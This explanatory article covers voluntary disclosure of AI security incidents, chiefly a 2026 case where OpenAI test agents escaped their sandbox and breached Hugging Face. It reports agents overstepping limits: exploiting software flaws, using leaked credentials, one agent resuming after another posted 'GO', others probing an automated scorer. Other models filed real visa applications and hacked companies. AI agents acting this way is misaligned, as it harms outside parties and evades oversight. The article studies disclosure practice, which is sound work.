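# Voluntary public disclosure of AI security incidents: how developers and affected companies publish technical accounts

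## What voluntary incident disclosure is and who takes part

In voluntary incident disclosure, a company tells the public about a security failure it was involved in, sooner or in more detail than the law requires. In AI, this covers cases where an AI system gets into computers it has no permission to use or somebody breaks into an AI company.

The practice drew wide attention in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was driving the agents. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, reported that the agents were its own and had been running in an internal test of hacking ability.

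Both companies decided for themselves what to publish, but Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had each informed them of incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. "Voluntary" therefore describes what the companies told the public and does not mean that no regulator knew.

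### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on an AI company, led to unauthorised access to real systems or another unintended effect on them. The developer is the company that built or was running the AI model involved. The affected party is the company, agency or user whose systems, accounts or data the intruder reached.

An agent is an AI model set up to take many actions on a computer by itself to complete a task. An evaluation is a test, run by the developer or an outside tester, of what a model can or will do. The test environment, which engineers often call a sandbox, is the set of computers meant to keep an evaluation apart from the internet and other systems.

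This definition of "incident" is broad, and US government bodies have been dividing it into narrower categories. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon of NIST, the US standards agency, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from an AI system's use or malfunction (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices with a narrower term, "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's name for advanced AI). In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and, in doing so, compromises the limits its operator set. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control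 incident. If an attacker plants hidden instructions and the agent follows them, the agencies count the agent as instructed. They also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The July intrusion fits both descriptions, since OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face suffered a break-in. Other events fit only one. Hoefer (2026) describes an example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. No security was breached, but the test had an unintended effect on a real system, and Anthropic reported it to the government.

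### Why tests of hacking ability run with safeguards reduced

Most of the 2026 cases began in training or testing, before the model had reached a customer or in a setting no customer uses. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The officer suspects the true number is over 80, but this is a personal estimate from someone whose firm sells security services.

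Tests of hacking ability are especially prone to this because of what they measure. A model on public sale has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block high-risk activity. If a tester leaves these protections on and the model fails to break into the target, the tester can't tell whether the model was unable to do it or refused. Developers want to know what the model could do if the protections failed, and OpenAI also uses the results to decide which safeguards a release needs. It therefore ran its evaluation, a benchmark called ExploitGym, on models with a reduced tendency to refuse and without the production classifiers. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models also ran without the system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic review of its commercial products.

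This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it relies almost entirely on the test environment to stop the model attacking a stranger's computer, because the developer has deliberately removed other safeguards. That environment is rarely sealed, though. Agents need to install software packages to do their work, so OpenAI gave them controlled access to packages through a third-party product, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that product. Mistakes can also leave the environment open. Reuters reported in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that runs tests for developers, had let OpenAI agents connect to the internet. CISA describes the October practices as aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

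The setting also explains why so much depends on the developer's willingness to speak. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and still could not identify the model. It named two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but neither was right. OpenAI held the transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. An affected party can work out from its own logs what an agent did on its machines, but it is much harder to work out why the agent did it and for whom.

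### Four stages of disclosure

A full disclosure has four stages: private notice to affected parties, a first public notice, a technical account and an outside investigation. The order can vary, and many incidents never receive a technical account or an outside investigation.

The people who have to change the passwords need private notice of which accounts or machines the agent reached, when, and which credentials it took. An explanation of the causes can wait. OpenAI's security team followed up an alert on 19 July, told Hugging Face of its agents' involvement on 20 July and went public on 21 July. It also began notifying the owners of other services after finding that agents had used four accounts across four services during the intrusion. Under the October practices, developers should give this kind of notice, including to third parties whose systems were used only to reach another target,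 and share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's own responders.

A developer can't report an incident until it detects it. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer writes, and the police complained about the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

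The first public notice is short and provisional. Hugging Face wrote its notice for customers. It listed what the intruder had reached (a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials) and where the company had found no tampering (public models and datasets). It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent account activity, and gave an address for questions. OpenAI said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders, the people who protect an organisation's computers, and to show what models can now do. Even these early notices were useful when read together. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary for security staff, SANS Internet Storm Center treated Hugging Face's notice as the victim's view and OpenAI's as the missing half, and called the pair one of the year's more instructive incidents for defenders.

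OpenAI's statement gave little detail. Within three days, executives at other AI companies were demanding more, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date.

The technical account, or post-mortem, is a detailed report of what happened, why, and what the company changed afterwards. Hugging Face published one by the end of July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts this 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had added to its own statement. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, about five weeks after its first notice. Other developers are the obvious readers, since many of them run similar tests in similar environments. Security teams want to know what to look for in their own logs, researchers want evidence about how models behave, and governments want to know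 whether existing rules are enough. Hoefer adds standards bodies, insurers and courts to the list, and notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is also very useful to anyone suing the company.

In an outside investigation, people who work for neither the developer nor the affected party examine the incident, because readers cannot check a developer's account of its own failure. For the July intrusion, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's report and drew on about 1,300 transcripts.

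The investigators' findings differed from OpenAI's earlier account on at least one point. In July OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The difference matters to anyone designing the next evaluation, because storing the answers more securely would not have removed the agents' reason to look for information about the scorer.

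The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced judgement calls in drafting. METR has since asked for deeper access in future cases. According to The Decoder, this includes searching training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of the data to see what caused it.

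### Software flaws and confidential channels

Reporting an incident is separate from reporting a software flaw, and a company can report the flaw properly without reporting the incident. The established routine for flaws is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. OpenAI did its part on 6 July by telling the supplier JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory, the package product in OpenAI's test environment. Agents had already used that flaw to take over OpenAI's copy of the software, but OpenAI did not disclose the takeover publicly at the time. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents that had got out through a separate flaw were compromising Hugging Face.

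A flaw report gets a product repaired, but it doesn't identify whose data an intruder reached or what the intruder was trying to do. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US federal agencies one procedure for incidents and another for vulnerabilities. The two processes do constrain each other, since a developer that publishes every detail of an incident before the supplier has a fix would reveal the flaw to attackers.

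Companies can also share information without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, runs a channel for them to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In its slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notification that a company sends to an authority within a set time. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum also warns against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting duties, presumably because companies would then share less.

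Public disclosure does not fit any of the three very well. A company that publishes a post-mortem on its website does not address it to a particular authority or follow a set deadline, and affected parties, customers and competitors all read the same text. This openness is the main advantage of public disclosure over a confidential channel, where outsiders cannot tell what members shared or whether anyone acted on it.

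### What "voluntary" means

No general US law requires AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September. Narrower duties exist for listed companies and for leaks of personal data, but these depend on harm to investors and individuals and do not require companies to explain why a model left its test environment. In Europe, it remains unclear whether the AI Act obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion to the authorities, Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*. They add that, as of the end of November, companies decide how, when and what to report.

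Voluntary disclosure can still happen under government pressure. In October a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The practices that the three agencies published that month remained optional, and in them the agencies asked for public disclosure "where appropriate". The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information the same month. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that by December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations.

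### Who takes part

The developer and the affected party hold most of the evidence, but five other roles are often involved. A testing contractor such as Irregular sets up or runs evaluations, so its mistakes can cause an incident for the developer. A software supplier such as JFrog has to fix the product that the AI agents exploited.

Outside investigators work on very different terms, so their checks deserve different weight. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, and OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the company's lawyers. METR published under its own name and took no fee, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

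Journalists matter most when the developer has not disclosed an incident. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported in September on an incident that OpenAI officials had known about for weeks. Fischer and Presta write that Google went nearly two months without telling the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed this only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

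Authorities receive private reports, ask follow-up questions and may investigate. They can also be affected parties, as the State Department and the Philadelphia police were, and as the Australian government was when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare statistics portal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also runs evaluations, and one of them became an incident. OpenAI was both developer and affected party in July, because its agents compromised part of the company's research infrastructure before and after they reached Hugging Face.

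Affected parties have the least say in voluntary disclosure. The Mitiga executive complained in TechRadar that the October practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents, when none of the victims on the executive's list was doing either at the time. That is a little unfair, since the practices do tell developers to notify those victims. But they give an outside organisation no way to make a developer answer its questions. Hugging Face, which logged 17,000 events, had to wait for OpenAI to recognise its own agents.

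## Precedents from cybersecurity: four ways companies have disclosed

People who respond to ordinary hacks would recognise Hugging Face's position in July 2026, because an outsider often notices the problem first while another company holds the records that explain it. The security industry has more than 25 years of practice at sharing information between the two, much of it voluntary, with mixed results.

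### Deadlines for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software can publish it at once, but attackers then learn about it before users have a fix. The finder can instead wait for the company to act, but that may be slow. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which OpenAI followed with JFrog, is a compromise in which the finder notifies the company privately and publishes later. The finder keeps the flaw confidential in between, a period called the embargo.

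The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a go-between for people who find software flaws and the companies that make the software. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines this role as gathering information from finders and coordinating its sharing among the people who need it. A finder can ask the centre for help, and the centre deals with the software makers, then publishes the details. The flaw also receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

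Menke (2000), *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported CERT/CC's announcement in October 2000 that it would publish every new flaw within that period, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing an established standard, and it negotiates dates with vendors when necessary.

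Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing details of it, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. Its researchers had previously let makers choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months under that arrangement, and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019).

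A deadline helps because a repair takes up the maker's engineers' time, while the risk from delay falls mostly on users who don't know about the flaw. The finder's main way to put pressure on the maker is to publish. Without a date set in advance, publishing starts a dispute in which the maker can accuse the finder of endangering the public. Project Zero states the date in its first message. After that, the researcher doesn't have to threaten anything, because the maker has to ask for more time and the team can refuse.

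The deadline usually holds. A maker that commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline can get a short extension, but beyond that the team had made exceptions in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws that stayed private for 216 days. If a maker decides not to fix a flaw, the researchers publish the details and their assessment of that decision.

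By July 2025, Google Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a fix, so makers had met the deadline 95.5% of the time. These are the team's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some makers handle its reports before other people's, so part of the speed may come from delaying fixes for flaws that carry no deadline.

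Critics object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The team replies that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of extra effort, and that anyone capable of it could probably find another flaw. That reply was easier to defend before AI agents could discover and use new flaws by themselves, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Google's Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules several times. In 2020 it tried keeping details private for the full 90 days even when a fix came early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The next change gave users 30 extra days to install a patch before the team published the technical details, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

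A Project Zero trial that Willis (2025) announced in July 2025 is more relevant to incidents. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical detail. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), includes a Windows flaw reported to Microsoft on 17 July 2025, with a deadline of 15 October. The entry shows outsiders that a problem exists and when they will hear more, but contains almost nothing that would help attackers. An AI developer could announce an incident in much the same way.

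A finder has bargaining power only because it holds the facts and can publish them without the maker's permission. Readers can rely on the report largely because they can check it against their own copy of the software. Victims of an AI agent rarely have these advantages. Hugging Face could have set a date for publishing its own logs, but it had no way to publish OpenAI's transcripts.

### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset: one attack method, three accounts

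People who find security vulnerabilities and the companies whose products contain them tend to have conflicting interests. In 2023, three large competitors shared an interest, and their disclosure went much more smoothly.

In late August 2023, Cloudflare, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which deliver or host a large share of the world's websites, began to see enormous floods of traffic from attackers trying to overload servers and knock sites offline. The attackers exploited a weakness in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. On 10 October the three companies published separate accounts of the method, which they called Rapid Reset, under a shared identifier, CVE-2023-44487.

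The attacks on Google peaked at 398 million requests per second, those on Cloudflare at 201 million and those on AWS at 155 million, according to The Hacker News' *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023). Google's previous record was 46 million and Cloudflare's 71 million, as Security Boulevard reported in *Cloudflare, Google, AWS Battle Record-Setting ‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attacks* (2023). The record attack on Cloudflare used only about 20,000 machines, and Cloudflare regularly sees networks of hijacked computers many times that size.

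The companies had been talking for weeks. Google shared intelligence and defensive methods with other cloud providers and maintainers of HTTP/2 software while the attacks were still under way. Cloudflare's chief security officer, Bourzikas, describes similar conversations in *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks*, as well as warnings to makers of web server software, who started work on patches. Cloudflare kept the attack method private until 10 October to give as many security suppliers as possible time to react. The three firms also informed operators of critical infrastructure, according to Cloudflare's technical account.

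Each company measured only the attacks on its own network, so the three traffic figures do not confirm one another. The accounts do corroborate one another on the method, because three competitors with separate data described the same technique. The shared CVE number also let an administrator who read any of the three accounts look up which software needed a patch. But a CVE number identifies a flaw, so it would not show that two companies were describing the same break-in.

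It was also among the easiest kinds of incident to disclose. All three companies had been attacked and had coped, and none had to admit to causing harm, so the rivals could agree on a publication date without much trouble. Cloudflare conceded that the first wave disrupted roughly 1% of requests, but publication mostly made the companies look competent, and Bourzikas's post also advertised Cloudflare's protection.

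### Okta: the customers knew first

Okta sells software that many companies' employees use to log in to their work systems. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into Okta's customer support system, where customers upload diagnostic files. Some of those files contained session tokens, which websites use to recognize someone who has already logged in. The intruder used these tokens against five customers.

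The password manager company 1Password detected suspicious activity on 29 September and told Okta the same day. Okta's security staff suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. On 2 October the security firm BeyondTrust caught somebody trying to use one of its administrator accounts, within 30 minutes after the firm uploaded a file to Okta's support site. BeyondTrust alerted Okta that day, asked it on 3 October to involve its security team, and explained its suspicions in calls on 11 and 13 October (BeyondTrust, 2023). Okta did not confirm the breach until 19 October.

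Meanwhile, BeyondTrust had to rely on the logs Okta chose to send. Marc Maiffret, BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that some of the company's own requests were missing from the logs and that he started "to feel a bit like a crazy person".

Okta's investigation advanced on 13 October, when BeyondTrust gave it an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta traced the address to a compromised account on 16 October and disabled the account the next day. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), admits in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that his team missed the suspicious downloads for 14 days while actively investigating. The intruder had opened files by a route the team was not checking, which produced a different type of log entry.

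Cloudflare found an attack on its own systems on 18 October and traced it to Okta. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, say that Cloudflare contacted Okta before Okta contacted Cloudflare. They urged Okta to "take any report of compromise seriously", and stated that the intruder still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October, a day after Okta says that access ended. Both companies may be describing the same facts, since Okta was still cancelling stolen tokens on 19 October and the intruder could have used one on Cloudflare after losing access to the support system.

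Okta published its first notice on 20 October, and its share price fell 11.6% that day, according to CRN's *Okta Didn’t Acknowledge Breach For More Than Two Weeks, Customer Says*. The notice gave no timeline, but BeyondTrust published one the same day, along with the intruder's IP addresses. 1Password followed on 23 October with *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023), which attached an incident report. 1Password revised the report two days later, after Okta sent more logs. Without these accounts, the public would not have known in October that Okta had been receiving warnings for nearly three weeks. Okta's own timeline, published on 3 November, broadly matched theirs.

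Customers could not work out how many others the breach had reached, because only Okta had the logs. In its first notice, Okta (2023) told customers that it had already notified everyone involved, and that anyone it had not contacted had no reason to worry about their Okta systems or support tickets. On 3 November, Okta put the number at 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. On 29 November, it announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system. Axios reported the change under the headline *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023).

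The two figures cover different kinds of exposure, so the jump is less dramatic than it looks. The attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers, and some of those files contained tokens. Most of the other customers lost only contact details, and a small group of US government customers on a separate support system lost nothing. The contact details still matter because many of these people were administrators, and a list of administrators is useful for phishing. For more than five weeks, Okta had given them no reason to be on guard.

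Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains how the company found the error by rechecking its own work after publication. Staff re-created the reports that the intruder had run and noticed that one downloaded file was much larger than their own version. The intruder had downloaded the list without the filter that staff had applied. No customer could have found the error from outside.

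In October 2023, Cloudflare described the attack as contained. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, disclosed the following February that Cloudflare had failed to replace four of the thousands of credentials stolen through Okta, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. In November, an intruder used them to reach the company's internal wiki, bug database and some of its source code. An independent assessment by CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare hired, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

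Okta and Cloudflare both made mistaken claims about where the damage stopped. A company can usually document what an intruder did from its logs. To rule out anything else, it needs complete logs and must have searched them correctly, and in the first weeks it often can't be sure of either. It is safer to treat an early count of victims as a minimum, particularly when nobody outside the company can check it.

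### Microsoft: an explanation that stayed wrong for six months

Okta corrected its estimate 26 days after publishing its account of the cause. Microsoft left a mistake uncorrected for more than six months, and knew about it for most of that time.

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, read Microsoft-hosted email from 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it forge proof that it was a legitimate user.

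Again, a customer noticed the intrusion first. The State Department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert rule, which went off in mid-June. Few other victims had those logs, and Microsoft could not supply past records to customers who had not bought them. The Commerce Department, for example, could not fully investigate what the intruders had done in its mailboxes.

Microsoft published two posts in July. Outsiders soon found gaps in them, and the security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could have given access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had indicated. A third post, on 6 September, appeared to settle how the hackers got the key. Microsoft wrote that a system crash in 2021 had saved a snapshot of memory containing the key, that the snapshot was later moved to a less protected network, and that the hackers had probably taken the key from there.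 Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft, but said its technical investigation was complete.

Microsoft had never found a snapshot with the key in it. It realised soon after publication that the September post was inaccurate, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government body, with members from inside and outside government, that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft told the Board about the inaccuracy in November but left the post unchanged. When the Board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal legally privileged advice. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and on 12 March, as the Board was finishing its review, it added a correction to the post.

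Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, and it had the better argument, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed it. Customers who believed the September post thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause, but nine months after the discovery its staff were still working through 46 hypotheses about the theft.

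Microsoft's September post is a useful warning that an account can seem candid without establishing the cause. The post was long, technical and specific, and it named a chain of errors that embarrassed the company, but Microsoft had shown only that the chain was possible. Readers of any technical account, including one about an AI model, should check whether the company found evidence of the stated cause or merely failed to rule it out.

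The private notices also went badly. Microsoft publicly named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning it first. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email prompting him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he didn't learn that someone had broken into his account until the FBI contacted him a month later. Other victims dismissed Microsoft's messages as spam. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies report suspected state-backed attacks to the government "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation", though Congress had passed a law in 2022 to make some cyber reporting mandatory. The board also recommended that companies tell customers what is still unknown and correct significant errors promptly.

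The Board could establish all this because it interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and kept asking questions. The Board said Microsoft cooperated fully. Wiz had shown in July 2023 that an outside firm could find technical gaps by itself, but it could not have learned that Microsoft privately doubted its own explanation.

That arrangement lasted until 20 January 2025, when a memo from the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that the memo did not mention the Board by name. But it removed all the Board's members from outside government, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). They had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies. In Axios' *Board firings,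 loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the review was at an early stage, and a former member expected that any successors would have to start again almost from nothing. The Board had completed three reviews since 2022. An administration was able to stop the fourth with a memo, which is a reason for caution about proposals to copy the Board for AI.

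### A flaw has a patch, and a model's behaviour may not

Software disclosure has a natural end point. The maker writes a patch, the same patch works on every copy of the product, and users can check whether they have installed it. The embargo covers the time this takes. But Bourzikas warned that new variants of Rapid Reset would keep appearing, and that patches "reduce your risk, but they don't eliminate it".

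An incident with an AI agent usually involves software flaws of this ordinary kind, and the old routine works for those. But the agent's behaviour also plays a part, and it comes from the agent's training and task rather than from any single line of code. A developer can retrain the model, change the test or watch the agent more closely, and then measure whether the behaviour has become rarer in the situations it tries, but it can't rule out the behaviour in other situations. For example, after OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw, its agents got out through another flaw days later.

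Waiting to publish until the problem is fixed is a poor rule for AI incidents, because the developer may never fix the behaviour. A 90-day deadline also means little if nobody can define what counts as a repair. It would make more sense to divide the account. The description of a software flaw can stay private until the supplier has a patch, while the developer can publish what the agent reached, and what it knows about why, on a fixed date whether or not anyone has a remedy. Some transcripts will contain working attack techniques, which the developer has good reason to withhold, but it can describe an agent's aims without publishing its code.

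Accounts of AI incidents are also harder to check. Anyone with a copy of Windows can test a report about Windows, but outsiders don't have the unreleased model, with its safeguards reduced, that broke out of a test. The closest parallel is the Storm-0558 case, in which CISA could recreate only part of the intrusion because it didn't have the stolen key. It relied on the State Department's logs for the rest.

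## OpenAI and Hugging Face: how two investigations became one public record

By 19 July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the same agents without knowing it. They connected their cases the next day and published what they knew in instalments over the next five weeks, with some of the most important facts coming last.

### Two separate investigations

The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered took place on the afternoon of 13 July. The company's security system, which uses language models to sort alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model that it ran on its own machines,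 and finished the analysis in hours. It said the work would usually take days.

That was enough to decide which credentials to replace and which machines to rebuild. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it had not yet identified the model and was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

OpenAI first responded as a customer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the break-in had affected any OpenAI data.

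Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package software Artifactory. Agents taking the ExploitGym test were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off the alert. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier without OpenAI noticing. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the attack.

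OpenAI's responders stopped the active test runs and traced the agents' activity to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The account belonged to a user of that service. Agents had found a leaked credential for it and had been storing files there.

### How the evidence matched

On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the storage account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its staff had also found the Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory.

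The credentials alone were weak evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where another intruder could have found them too. In its August report, OpenAI treated the overlap only as a sign that the two cases might be the same. The storage account was better evidence, since two unrelated attackers would be unlikely to keep their files in the same stranger's account. The hostname pointed to OpenAI in particular. OpenAI does not say in the report when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether anyone there had recognised it before the two teams spoke.

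The two cases were connected by chance. OpenAI sent Hugging Face a routine request to cancel some passwords, and learned from the reply that its own agents were the intruders. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. It is also a good reason to send private notices early and include specific identifiers, because a vague warning about suspicious activity would have given Hugging Face nothing to look up in its records.

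Each company needed the other for more than the identification. Hugging Face could see more of the attack than most victims can, because while fighting off the intruder it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they were using as a base. It matched those logs to its own records and reconstructed much of the attack. But the logs could not show how the agents had got out of OpenAI's test environment, so Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's public statement for that part.

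OpenAI could learn little about the damage from its transcripts. Only Hugging Face could determine which of the data belonged to customers and which stolen credentials still worked.

### The first statement and the demand for more

OpenAI disclosed the incident in a post on 21 July. It attributed the incident to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and a more capable "pre-release model". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, contributed a quotation thanking OpenAI for its collaboration and arguing that no company working in secret would solve AI safety alone.

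In the statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own systems before the two teams spoke. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". This is accurate about the 19 July alert, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face independently.

Reuters reported the same week that OpenAI had noticed the incident only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI responded that the story contained inaccuracies but did not elaborate, according to a later Reuters article published in Khaleej Times, *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). The dates OpenAI published in August support Reuters' main claim.

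AI executives soon wanted more detail. The questions that Fortune printed on 24 July included how the model had rationalised its behaviour, which nobody could answer without the transcripts. OpenAI replied that outside advisers were helping with its review and that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July.

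Pressure on OpenAI grew a few days later, when Hugging Face published its long post-mortem. According to Fortune (2026), security researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in the industry wanted OpenAI to share what it had learned. OpenAI now promised its technical report "in the coming weeks".

OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside the report on 26 August. It includes extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read what was happening, called it unethical and declined to join.

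These extracts partly answer the question about rationalisation. But OpenAI chose them, and readers cannot tell from a handful of lines how often agents hesitated or refused. Complete transcripts would show that, but they would also contain working attack methods and other people's passwords, so OpenAI had a real reason not to post them all. Instead, it let the outside investigators read some of them.

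### A joint account in separately signed texts

The companies never issued a single agreed document. Hugging Face published its post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), under its own name, with contributions from OpenAI. The page is dated 27 July, but Reuters dated it to 28 July, perhaps because of time zones. JFrog published a statement on 27 July. OpenAI updated its own post on 28 July and announced the next day that CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research were involved. Modal, a cloud company whose customer was running the machine the agents used as a base, gave its account to Reuters.

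Hugging Face's post-mortem was by far the most detailed of these. It covered about 17,600 actions, sorted into some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Reports of the attack's length differ mainly because they count different things. Hugging Face counted roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure, in a passage that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives four and a half days for the whole campaign, including the time agents spent on the outside machine.

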